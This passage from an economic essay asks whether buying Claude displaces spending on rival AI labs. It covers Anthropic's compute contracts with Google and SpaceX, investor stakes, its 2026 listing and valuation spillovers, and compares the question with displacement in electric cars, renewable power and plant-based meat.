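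Later spending gives a rough estimate of the lost revenue. Willison (2026), commenting on Hammond's article, reports that Fable 5 made up 8% of what businesses on Ramp spent on Anthropic in July, when it was available all month, and Opus 4.8 made up 28%. If Fable 5's share would also have been 8% in June, losing it for 18 days cost Anthropic at most about 5% of a month's revenue, or roughly $190 million at May's sales. The actual loss was probably smaller, because many users would have switched to Opus 4.8. It could have been larger if Fable 5 was more popular in June, before Anthropic added restrictions.

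Those restrictions also make the recovery hard to interpret. When Fable 5 came back, it sent some coding and cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic planned to let subscribers use only half their allowance on Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, and Anthropic released Opus 5, which was cheaper than Fable 5, later that month, so the products available in July differed from those available in June.

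Most of Fable 5's use probably went back to older Claude models, since the launch studies found that new Claude models had mostly replaced older ones. The consultancy Forrester also expected little direct loss so soon after a launch. The published data aren't enough to determine how the rest divided among OpenAI, open models and people who waited, or to estimate d for a company's first contract with Anthropic.

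The March outages might be a better test. When all of Claude goes down for a few hours, customers have no older Claude model to fall back on, and little else changes in that time. If OpenRouter released hourly records for individual developers, an economist could see which ones switched to OpenAI and which waited. But the results would mostly describe customers whose software can change models automatically, and customers might respond differently to losing Claude permanently.

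### What Anthropic pays Google and SpaceX

Anthropic spent about 58 cents of every dollar of third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure. Some of the companies that receive this money, including Google and SpaceX, train frontier models themselves. We have so far counted all of it as Anthropic's.

Sean reports from the amended S-1 of 2 November that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic also expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031 on capacity that uses Google's TPU chips, supplied by several companies including Google. The computing and infrastructure commitments in the amended filing total $895.4 billion, more than the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz found in the original.

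The SpaceX deal is larger in the short run. When SpaceX filed in May to sell shares, Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month. Zinner reports that by October the agreements were worth up to $120.5 billion and ran into 2029. Payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, more than the average minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined.

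The table divides these yearly amounts by Anthropic's revenue, which is about $68 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. The last column shows the same ratios if revenue doubled and the payments didn't change.

| | Contract | Average per year | Per dollar of current revenue | Per dollar if revenue doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | $37 billion at full delivery | 55 cents | 27 cents |
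| Google | at least $121.3 billion | $16.5 billion | 24 cents | 12 cents |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | $11.0 billion | 16 cents | 8 cents |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | $6.7 billion | 10 cents | 5 cents |

The amounts in the fourth column add up to more than a dollar because Anthropic has ordered capacity for a much larger business than it had in the third quarter. Google's payments may also start below their average and grow later, so the last column is a better guide to 2027 if Anthropic's sales keep growing. In that column, about 39 cents of a customer's dollar could reach Google and SpaceX as revenue, and another 13 cents could reach Amazon and Microsoft.

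If a company moves $1 million from Gemini to Claude, and Google gets back 12 cents of each dollar through its contract with Anthropic, Google's revenue falls by $880,000 rather than $1 million. If the company would otherwise have bought from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX both gain from the switch. But OpenAI also pays suppliers, and has long relied on Microsoft's cloud service, so a fair comparison would subtract what OpenAI's suppliers would have received.

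### The next customer and the average customer

These averages overstate how much one more sale adds to suppliers' revenue in the next few months. Google will receive its minimum even if Anthropic uses less capacity than it expected. Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them, though it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. A new Claude contract doesn't raise those payments, and a boycott wouldn't lower them unless Anthropic ran out of money. Sales affect Google's revenue later, when Anthropic decides how much more capacity to order.

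SpaceX's income is much more sensitive to Claude's sales than Google's is. The initial periods of SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic end in January and March 2027, and after that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Claude's sales fell, Anthropic could therefore stop paying SpaceX within months. The loss would be large for SpaceX. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the contract is worth 63% of SpaceX's revenue for a year, while Google's contract is worth about 4% of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. A buyer who particularly wants to avoid supporting Grok thus has more reason to worry about SpaceX's contract than about Google's, even though Google's is larger.

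The notice period also gives Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, some power over a competitor. If SpaceX takes its chips back to train Grok, Anthropic may have to ration Claude again, and some of its customers will go elsewhere.

### Rivals that own part of Anthropic

Google is also one of Anthropic's main shareholders. Under an agreement signed in March 2026, it bought about $10 billion of shares and promised up to $20 billion more before the end of 2030. It can defer some of that money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so each sale of Claude makes the funding slightly more secure. The contracts cap Google's ownership at 14.99%, though Google can waive the cap. The State of AI cites reports that Google holds roughly 14%.

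The shares don't let Google run Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. Google does benefit if Anthropic's success raises the company's value. A $100 billion increase would add $14 billion on paper to a 14% stake. Google could spend that gain on Gemini only by selling shares or borrowing against them, and it may not need to because it already earns so much from other businesses.

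Buying Anthropic's shares also left Google with $10 billion less to spend on Gemini, although some of that money returns when Anthropic pays Google for computing.

Amazon has a similar arrangement, with its stake capped at 12% and no votes. It valued its position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, and has promised up to $15 billion more as new computing capacity arrives. Amazon's own models are weaker competitors than Gemini, but it has also committed $50 billion to OpenAI, most of it conditional. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Microsoft is also a major shareholder in OpenAI.

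### Revenue and profit

A supplier has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity before it can put any of Anthropic's money into its own models. *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that SpaceX's AI business lost more than $6 billion last year and almost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's payments may therefore reduce a loss instead of producing a profit, but a company that loses less can afford to keep competing for longer. If SpaceX had already bought the chips and would otherwise have left them idle, almost everything it receives above the cost of running them is extra cash.

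Suppose SpaceX receives 27 cents of each dollar and keeps 30% of that after costs, or about 8 cents. If it spends all 8 cents on Grok, the effect is larger than that of 8 cents in revenue at OpenAI, which also has to pay to serve its customers. At the gross margin of about 40% that UncoverAlpha estimates for both labs, OpenAI would need 20 cents of revenue to have 8 cents left for new models. With r at 0.6 and no other spillover, the share of a contract that must come from rivals would rise from 60% to 80%. The 30% is invented, and SpaceX might spend the money on rockets instead. The example also assumes that payments to SpaceX rise and fall with Claude's sales, which will be truer after March 2027 than before.

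### Whether Claude uses chips that a rival would have used

Someone defending the purchase can reply that SpaceX gives up computing capacity in return for the money. Chips and electricity used to serve Claude's customers can't be used to train Grok at the same time. If Musk would otherwise have used those chips to build a larger model, Anthropic may be holding back a less careful rival by renting them.

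SpaceX's own account contradicts this, at least for the original deal. In its filing, SpaceX describes the contract as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity", which it can take back for its own projects if needed. It also says it has "sufficient capacity" to train and serve its own models and meet its obligations to Anthropic, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. When it filed, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the two sites it rents to Anthropic, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Musk also said he was discussing similar deals with other companies, so one of them might have rented the chips if Anthropic hadn't.

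SpaceX was trying to attract investors, so it had a reason to sound unconcerned about capacity. The contract has since grown to two and a half times its original monthly size, so the reply may be stronger now than it was in May. If Grok's developers have to wait for chips in 2027 because Claude's customers are using them, Anthropic is slowing a rival down for as long as SpaceX chooses to keep renting them out.

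The reply is weaker over several years, because SpaceX can use Anthropic's money to buy more chips, and it lists making its own among its planned investments. The reply is also weaker for capacity that suppliers build because Anthropic ordered it. Google and its partners have years to make the TPUs due between 2028 and 2031, and might make fewer without Anthropic's order. Any chips made only because of that order wouldn't have gone to Gemini, so using them for Claude takes nothing away from Google.

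It would hold over a longer period if chip factories or power companies couldn't expand. Extra money would then mostly raise prices, and every chip Anthropic rented would be one fewer for Google, SpaceX or OpenAI. Supply does show some signs of being tight. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late. But Anthropic's computing bill grew by 77% in one quarter, so suppliers were still finding a great deal of capacity for a lab that could pay.

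## Anthropic's fundraising and stock market listing

Customers have paid for most of Anthropic's spending so far, but most of the cash it holds came from investors, who bought shares because they expected its sales to keep growing. A new contract can therefore add to a lab's budget twice, first when the customer pays and again when the lab next sells shares.

### From a sale to a more capable model

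The second effect is that a sale can make the lab's capital cheaper. When a customer signs a contract that it will probably renew, investors forecast more revenue for later years and will pay more for the lab's shares. The lab can then raise the same amount by selling less of the company, or raise more by selling the same fraction. If it raises more and spends the extra money on chips and researchers, it can train more capable models sooner.

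Suppose investors value a lab at 20 times its annual revenue. A customer who pays $1 million a year adds $20 million to the lab's value. If the lab then sells 5% of its shares, it raises $1 million more than it would have without that customer. The investors' million may matter more than the customer's, because the lab can spend all of it on new models. At the 40% gross margin that UncoverAlpha estimated for Anthropic and OpenAI, serving the customer would take $600,000 of the customer's million and leave $400,000 for new models.

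A one-off project would add much less to the lab's value, since investors pay for the revenue they expect in future years. A customer who stays may also spend more. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now pay Anthropic about nine times as much in total.

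Small changes in investors' growth forecasts can affect a lab's valuation more than large contracts do. If a lab has $80 billion of annual revenue and slightly more optimistic investors value it at 20.1 times revenue instead of 20, its value rises by $8 billion. At the old multiple, it would need $400 million a year in new contracts to gain as much.

### What investors have paid

*Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, values the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. The table shows the three times Anthropic raised money in 2026. Its revenue column uses annualised figures from shortly before each one. The February multiple is too high because it uses revenue from the end of 2025, the latest figure available.

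| | Raised | Value of company | Fraction sold | Annualised revenue | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | $9 billion | 42 |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 (listing) | $81.3 billion | $1.5 trillion | 5.4% | $80 billion | 19 |

The listing was close to the illustration, valuing Anthropic at 19 times annual revenue instead of 20 and selling 5.4% of the company instead of 5%. It raised about $1.02 for each dollar of annual revenue. Anthropic may not have received all of that money, because it planned for some existing shareholders to sell shares too and keep the proceeds.

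It is harder to establish how much of the money goes into research. *Private Company Research Note* cites a leaked figure of $4.1 billion for training in 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was about $4.6 billion. Sacra puts computing and infrastructure costs at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but that figure includes the cost of serving customers as well as research. SemiAnalysis, another research firm, expected Anthropic to use its margins to invest further in new models.

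Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes the offering as the largest in history, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. According to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, and closed at just over $97. They then fell below the offer price to a low of $73.85 and recovered to about $110 by 1 December, according to Scott's *Anthropic (NASDAQ: ANT) Stock's 49% Rebound* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports a record of $123.18 on 3 December and a close of $119.68. At that closing price, Anthropic is worth about $2.2 trillion, or 27 times its annualised revenue.

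The rise in Anthropic's share price since the listing has brought the company no cash, because investors are now buying the shares from each other. If Anthropic had sold the same number of shares at $119.68, the offering would have raised about $117 billion. But a higher price will help the next time it sells shares, and it already makes the shares Anthropic offers more attractive to researchers it wants to hire.

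### A model that starts from one subscription

A simple model from an online forum for effective altruists follows the same chain from a $20 subscription to estimate how much a subscriber would have to donate to AI safety charities to offset the harm. Its central guess is that each dollar of revenue adds $7 to the lab's valuation, and it assumes the lab raises and spends 5% to 20% of that increase. The model divides this extra spending by the $66 billion it estimates frontier labs will spend in 2026. It then multiplies the result by the cost of offsetting all the harm that AI companies do, which it puts at $300 million to $10 billion.

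With $7, 10% and a cost of $5 billion, each dollar of subscription adds 70 cents of spending and requires a donation of about 5 cents. The model's median donation is 6 cents, but its mean is 87 cents because of a small chance of very large harm. The model's author, who pays for Claude, decided to donate a dollar for every dollar of subscription.

The $7 figure now looks low, since Anthropic's value rose by about $16 for each extra dollar of annualised revenue between February and November 2026. Part of that rise probably reflected better models, which would have impressed investors even if sales had grown more slowly, so the effect of revenue alone may be smaller. The range of 5% to 20% looks reasonable, since Anthropic raised about $176 billion in 2026, or 12% of its value at the listing.

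The weakest assumption is that the lab spends the money it raises. When Anthropic filed to go public, it still had most of the money it had raised. At the end of September, before the listing, it had $146.6 billion available, including an unused credit line. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of its computing and other commitments fall due in the following 12 months. An extra dollar from investors might therefore go unspent for a year or more. It is more likely to matter later, because about $447.5 billion of the commitments fall due before 2031.

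The model's figure of $66 billion for total spending is also inconsistent with its own assumptions. It assumes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI raised $63 billion in 2025, that this money will last 18 months, and that these labs account for half of all spending, which gives $84 billion a year. Both figures are now far too low, because Anthropic's commitments for the next 12 months exceed the model's total for all labs. A larger total makes each dollar seem less harmful only because the model holds total harm fixed however much the industry spends. If harm grows with spending, the larger total makes no difference.

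The model also counts the capital that a Claude subscription brings Anthropic but not the capital that OpenAI loses if the subscriber would otherwise have paid for ChatGPT. If both labs turn revenue into new capital at the same rate, the harm and the benefit grow together and the break-even share for a contract doesn't change. But if a dollar of sales leads to $2 of spending at the careful lab and $1.50 at a rival, the harm per dollar at the careful lab compared with rivals (r) rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Even with no spillover, rivals would then have to lose 80% of the contract's value, instead of 60%, for the purchase to break even.

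### How Anthropic's success could raise money for rivals

Investors can value an unlisted AI lab by comparing it with a listed one. The financial data firm PitchBook made this point in the subtitle of its note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). OpenAI, which had not listed, was worth $852 billion when it raised $122 billion in March, according to *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in October. At 19 times annualised revenue, Anthropic's multiple when it listed, OpenAI would be worth about $940 billion. At Anthropic's multiple of 27 two weeks later, in early December, OpenAI would be worth $1.35 trillion, even if nothing about the company had changed.

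An ordinary Claude contract has little effect of this kind because it raises Anthropic's revenue and value by roughly the same proportion. The ratio of value to revenue stays about the same, and so does the estimate of OpenAI's value based on it. The comparison helps OpenAI only when investors become more confident about AI companies in general. It could hurt OpenAI if investors value Anthropic highly because they expect it to win OpenAI's customers.

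Sales also provide evidence about how much people will pay for AI. Dina (2026) made this point in a headline on the morning of the listing, quoting a description of the listing as "an important barometer for investors' AI appetite". To judge how much people will pay, investors should look at total demand. If Anthropic gains $1 billion in sales and OpenAI loses $1 billion, investors learn which lab customers prefer, but not that customers will spend more. The spillover, g, therefore counts only new spending.

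If $1 billion of new spending on Claude convinced investors that OpenAI was worth 1% more than in March, OpenAI's value would rise by $8.5 billion. OpenAI sold about 14% of itself that month. Selling the same share again would raise an extra $1.2 billion, so g would be 1.2. If the rise in value were only 0.1%, g would be 0.12. With r at 0.6, the share of a contract that must come from rivals would be 82% in the first case and 64% in the second. Nobody seems to have measured which case is closer to the truth, but g has probably fallen over time. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $1 billion, according to AllMind. Another billion would have doubled it and might have changed many investors' minds about the whole industry, whereas the same amount now adds about 1%.

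Suppliers can also pass the money on. According to Patience, financing in October had become hard for some data-centre companies to get but remained easy for others. Firmus, an Australian operator, scrapped its listing, while Lambda borrowed $1 billion against its chips. He thinks the difference was whether a creditworthy customer had already signed a contract. Microsoft and Anthropic together account for about 85% of the contracted business of Nscale, a British data-centre company that was preparing to list. Every Claude subscription makes Anthropic's promise to pay such a company a little more credible, and the company can borrow against that promise to build data centres. When Anthropic's contract ends, OpenAI or xAI may rent the same buildings.

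In the short run, though, Anthropic competes with rivals for chips. It spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which it said cost significantly more than computing under its long-term contracts. If its demand raises the short-term price, OpenAI gets less computing for its money until suppliers add enough capacity.

### Share prices around Anthropic's news

If Anthropic's success raises money for the whole industry, good news about its revenue should raise the value of OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Nvidia. If it mostly takes customers from rivals, OpenAI should lose value, while Nvidia, which sells chips to many labs, might not move much. Almost no clean test of these predictions exists, because Anthropic published its third-quarter revenue on 2 November, before its shares had a market price, and has not yet reported a quarter as a listed company.

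Investors had already seen an early figure in October. Mowshowitz reports that revenue growth of only 45% lowered Anthropic's value in prediction markets by about 4%, and he thinks the fall was small because traders already knew about its difficult summer. In the same month, shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing to AI companies, fell 15.5% in one day and another 8% the next. Patience attributes the first fall to bad inflation data that made another interest rate rise more likely. CoreWeave has borrowed heavily, so higher rates would have hurt it even if Claude had sold well.

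The table below gives several more comparisons from the weeks after the listing, none of them about revenue. The first row draws on Stan and on a headline in Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*. The second comes from Moadel's *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (2026), the third from Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), and the last from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026).

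| 2026 | News | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Anthropic's first day of trading | +17% | Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron gave up gains; US indexes hit seven-month lows |
| 23 November | Return of Nvidia's chief executive | down | AI infrastructure shares surged |
| 30 November | Anthropic's training delay | +8% in early trading | not given |
| 2 December | none clearly linked | +5.7% from the open | AMD +2.5%, Nvidia −1.4% |

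The share prices of Anthropic and its suppliers often moved in opposite directions, which counts against the simplest version of the spillover argument. One possible reason is that investors sold shares in chip makers to buy Anthropic. If so, the listing took capital from other AI companies, much as a Claude contract can take revenue from OpenAI. Labs could also take capital from each other. OpenAI and Anthropic together received 74% of all venture capital in February, according to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*, so they were drawing on many of the same investors. But the whole market fell on the day of the listing, and Moadel suggests that worries about governance and the supply of new shares held Anthropic's price back the following week. Three or four days of prices are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

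Google's and SpaceX's share prices would be hard to interpret even with better data. Google owns roughly 14% of Anthropic, so the rise in Anthropic's share price from $83 to $119.68 added about $90 billion to the value of its stake. Google's shares could rise on good Claude sales even if investors thought Gemini was losing customers. SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic, so Claude's growth supports SpaceX's revenue whatever happens to Grok. SpaceX also listed first, at $1.77 trillion, and Nolan reported that Anthropic was aiming for $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Investors may therefore have used SpaceX's price to judge Anthropic's rather than the reverse.

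One lab's success can hurt suppliers. In January 2025, Nvidia lost 17% of its value after DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model, as investors worried that labs would need fewer of its chips. Claude's success should be better for Nvidia because it depends on customers who pay for large amounts of computing. Investors seem to have made a similar link between OpenAI's revenue and demand for computing in October 2026, when chip makers and computing companies lost value after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was closer to $50 billion than the widely reported $70 billion.

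DeepSeek also shows how easily a study of share prices around a particular date can go wrong. Nvidia's big fall came a week after the release of R1. An economist who checked only the release day would have missed it, while one who checked the next two weeks would also have picked up plenty of unrelated news. A better test for Anthropic would compare each quarter's revenue with analysts' forecasts, since share prices should already reflect the revenue they expected. The economist would then measure how rivals' shares moved in the few hours after the results were announced, minus the movement of the whole market. She would need years of quarterly results to be confident of the answer.

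### Whether a rival that loses sales slows down

The case for buying from a careful lab assumes that a rival with less revenue builds less. OpenAI's difficulties lend some support to this assumption. OpenAI missed its targets for users and revenue, and SemiAnalysis mentions a report that it had pushed its own listing back to 2027, which led some people to question whether the labs could keep raising money. Axios cites a projection that OpenAI would spend $14 billion more in 2026 than it earned. A lab in that position depends on investors, and losing customers makes it harder to raise more money from them.

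But OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, enough to cover a loss of that size for more than eight years, although its spending commitments will probably grow. In the near term, it can respond to lost customers by competing harder, as it did when it moved chips from its video app to coding agents. It has also been cheaper. In *Is revenue the wrong way to value AI?*, Albergotti (2026) found that he could work much longer on an OpenAI subscription than on a $20 Claude plan before hitting a limit. He suggests that a lab might be wise to give up revenue now to gain customers later. Such competition may already be reducing Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts lowered it by about $600 million from one quarter to the next.

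If rivals respond to lost revenue by competing harder, d has to be higher. Suppose that for every dollar a rival loses, it moves money from other projects into frontier models, and that this does as much extra harm as 25 cents of revenue would. Taking a dollar from it then does only 75 cents' worth of good, so with r at 0.6 and no spillover, d would have to exceed 80% instead of 60%.

How a rival responds to lost sales probably depends on how much cash it has. Google can pay for Gemini out of its other businesses, so losing customers to Claude may change its plans without shrinking its budget. OpenAI has enough cash for now, so a contract signed in December 2026 is more likely to affect what it works on next year than how much computing it can afford. If investors became less willing to fund OpenAI, lost sales would start to limit the size of its models.

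### When more money doesn't mean faster progress

Anthropic has shown that it will sometimes leave money unused. Less than two weeks after the record listing, Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. Anthropic had so much cash that a shortage of money can't have been the reason. He also announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next one. In June, in the same week that Anthropic filed confidentially for the listing, Buntz (2026) reported in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that the company wanted the world to have the option to slow down.

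The shares rose about 8% on the morning the delay was announced, but they were already recovering from their low, so the announcement may have had nothing to do with the rise. Outside shareholders also have limited power to object. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the directors. Axios expects public investors to demand growing profits from the labs. That pressure could speed up the search for customers but also limit spending on research that won't pay off for years.

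The delay seems to have gained very little time. Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The 14-day wait may have a larger effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put it into the group's model of AI progress and found that it delayed superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require, delayed it by 126 days. They explain that the effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

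Extra revenue may matter more than the effect of the six-week delay suggests. If six weeks without the largest training run sets a lab back only a few days, then money that brought such a run forward by six weeks would gain only a few days. But revenue also pays for chips, researchers and smaller experiments. Anthropic kept all of these during the delay, while a lab that had lost six weeks of revenue might have had to give some of them up.

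In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the amount. A lab with more revenue therefore doesn't necessarily train a much larger model. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test the ideas that lead to better algorithms.

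AI labs may also be getting faster at turning money into research. In its amended filing, Anthropic warned that AI might "imminently" speed up progress enough to meet the company's own definition of dramatic acceleration. When people do most of the research, a lab that receives another $1 billion has to find and train good researchers before it can use all of the money well. If Claude does more of the work, the lab can rent more chips and have more copies of Claude working on the next model within weeks.

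## Electric cars, renewable power and plant-based meat

Economists have had longer to study other markets where people buy a less harmful product hoping it displaces a worse one. An electric car may replace a gasoline car, a wind farm a coal plant, and a plant-based burger a beef one. Researchers have estimated something like d in all three markets, although they usually count cars, kilowatt-hours or cattle instead of dollars.

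### What electric cars replaced

The benefit of an electric car depends on what its buyer would otherwise have driven. Xing, Leard and Li estimated this in their 2021 paper *What Does an Electric Vehicle Replace?*, using a survey of Americans who bought new cars between 2010 and 2014. The survey recorded the vehicle each buyer chose and the others they had considered. The researchers used these second choices to build a demand model in which people's tastes differ, then removed every electric car from it and calculated what the buyers would have chosen instead.

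The cars that electric cars replaced were already fairly efficient. On average they went 4.2 miles further on a gallon than the typical new car, and 12% of electric cars replaced a hybrid. The plain logit assumes proportional substitution, so it would have wrongly predicted that many electric-car buyers would otherwise have bought large pickups.

If the average new car gets 25 miles per gallon, it uses 480 gallons to go 12,000 miles. A car that gets 29.2 uses 411. If electric cars replace cars that get 29.2 miles per gallon, assuming that they replace average cars overstates the gasoline saved by about a sixth.

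Xing and colleagues also simulated the market without the federal tax credit for electric cars. They found that 70% of the credits went to households that would have bought an electric car anyway. A campaign for Claude could similarly overstate its effect by counting customers who had already chosen it.

The main weakness is the age of the data. Few electric models were on sale before 2015, and many were small cars for people who already cared about fuel use. The gap should shrink as carmakers sell more electric SUVs and pickups, because people who buy these would otherwise have chosen vehicles that burn more fuel.

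### How much fossil power other sources displace

York (2012), in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, used data on up to 132 countries from 1960 to 2009. He used regressions to estimate how a country's fossil energy use per person changed when it got more energy from other sources, after adjusting for GDP per person. The coefficient would be −1 if each unit of other energy replaced a unit of fossil energy, and 0 if it replaced none.

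For electricity, York's main coefficient was −0.089, so a country needed about 11 extra kilowatt-hours from other sources to displace one from fossil fuels. For all energy use, the coefficient was −0.128, or −0.219 after he also adjusted for urbanisation, manufacturing and the age of the population. The table shows his electricity results alongside later ones from Dyrstad, Skonhoft and colleagues, whose paper *Does economic growth eat up environmental improvements?* covers 27 mostly rich countries from 1980 to 2014.

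| | Fossil power displaced by one extra kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| York, all non-fossil sources | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| York, nuclear | 0.16 to 0.22 |
| York, hydropower | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| York, wind, solar and other renewables | no clear effect |
| Dyrstad and colleagues, same year | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| Dyrstad and colleagues, long run | 0.4 to 1.0 |

We can learn little from York's result for wind and solar, as he acknowledged, because non-hydro renewables made up less than 4% of non-fossil energy. His method can also understate displacement by any non-fossil source in growing countries. Suppose a country's factories switch from coal boilers to electric ones, so it needs more electricity than expected from its GDP and builds both gas plants and dams. Fossil and non-fossil power both rise, and the regression shows little displacement, even if the country would have built twice as many gas plants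 without the dams. Similarly, OpenAI's growth can make it hard to see the business it loses to Claude.

York also measured only the effect within the same year, although power companies take years to change what they build. Dyrstad and colleagues allowed for this delay. In one version of their model, an extra kilowatt-hour displaces 0.13 kilowatt-hours of fossil power in the first year, and 79% of any change in fossil power carries over to the next year. If the extra supply continues, the second year adds another 0.10, the third adds 0.08, and the total eventually reaches about 0.6.

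The delay explains only part of the difference from York. Without it, the same 27 countries gave a figure of 0.35, about four times York's, so the choice of countries matters too. The long-run estimates ranged from about 0.4 for countries that used little fossil power to between 0.8 and 1 for those that used a lot. Their main weakness is the assumption that non-fossil supply changes for outside reasons, such as subsidies, rather than in response to demand.

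Fossil power in the 27 countries grew even with this much displacement, because total electricity production nearly doubled. *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, which covers 146 countries up to 2021, also found only partial displacement. But estimates based on year-to-year changes, mostly in richer countries, suggest that wind and solar displace coal and oil almost one for one.

Displacement is easiest to see over short periods on a single grid, where supply has to match demand at every moment. If the wind picks up and nobody uses more electricity, some other plant has to produce less. In California, a 1% rise in wind power cut thermal generation by 0.33% and emissions by 0.31%, according to *What are the real implications for CO2 as generation from renewables increases?* (2024). The percentage drop in emissions was therefore about 95% of the percentage drop in thermal generation.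 These figures don't measure whether cheap wind power leads people to use more electricity years later.

### Whether plant-based burgers replace beef

Neuhofer and Lusk (2022), in *Most plant-based meat alternative buyers also buy meat*, tracked the purchases of 38,966 US households from November 2018 to November 2020. About 20% bought a plant-based burger or similar product at least once, and 86% of those households also bought ground meat.

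Households that bought plant-based products spent $97.78 on ground meat over the two years, compared with $112.74 for the whole sample. They spent an average of $34.04 on the plant-based products. If the whole $15 difference were displacement, d would be about 44%. But these households were more likely to have only one person, and many may have eaten less meat to begin with. After their first plant-based purchase, their average spending on ground meat rose from 70 cents a week to $1.20. On that comparison, d seems to be below zero.

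The pandemic weakens the second comparison because it began during the study, and households in general bought more ground meat to cook at home. A family that tried its first plant-based burger in early 2020 would probably have spent more on beef that spring anyway.

*Demand for Plant-Based Meat Alternatives and the Role of Habit Formation* (Neuhofer, Lusk and Ortez, 2025), a later analysis of the same kind of data, found that households that had bought a lot of ground beef were less likely to choose plant-based products. It also found that plant-based products and ground meats were complements in the same shopping basket. That could mean people like eating both, or that a family buys beef for most of its members and a plant-based burger for the vegetarian.

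Displacement also depends on the product. Nouve, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 136,553 households in *Disaggregated Substitution Patterns Between Plant‐Based and Animal Meats* and found that plant-based patties were substitutes for beef patties, while plant-based bacon was a complement to real bacon. Milk shows much more displacement. The Vegan Society's *Yes, alternative proteins do displace demand for animal products* cites a study by Slade in which each extra gallon of non-dairy milk was associated with 0.43 to 0.6 gallons less dairy milk. Slade covered only household purchases and attributed only a small part of the decline in dairy milk to the alternatives.

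Restaurants provide a test closer to a model launch. The Humane and Sustainable Food Lab analysed 1.2 million transactions at seven restaurants that offered products such as the Impossible burger. It found essentially no evidence that customers bought less meat, even when it followed the same customers over time. Many tried the new products, and a substantial number ordered their Impossible burger with bacon. The estimates around each launch suggested a drop in meat purchases but were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so a small effect remains possible. The new products also cost $1 to $2.50 more than meat.

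By contrast, Becker and colleagues found that meat purchases fell by about 7 percentage points when six British workplace cafeterias replaced one meat or fish dish with a plant-based one. Unlike the restaurants, which only added an option, the cafeterias also removed one. A buyer who signs with Anthropic only adds an option, since ChatGPT remains on sale to everyone else.

### From burgers to cattle

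Ranchers don't necessarily raise fewer cattle when shoppers buy less ground beef. *Impact of Plant-Based Meat Alternatives on Cattle Inventories and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Lusk et al., 2021) uses a model of the US cattle industry to estimate that if plant-based meat became 10% cheaper, people would eat 23% more of it, but cattle production would fall by only about 0.15%.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Impact of Plant-Based Meat Alternatives on Cattle*, which explains the same model, estimates the fall in ground beef at 1.2%, eight times the fall in cattle. The fall in cattle is smaller because producers can sell more of each animal as steaks and other cuts and export more beef. Plant-based products also made up only 1.4% of US meat sales, so even a large percentage increase amounted to very little meat.

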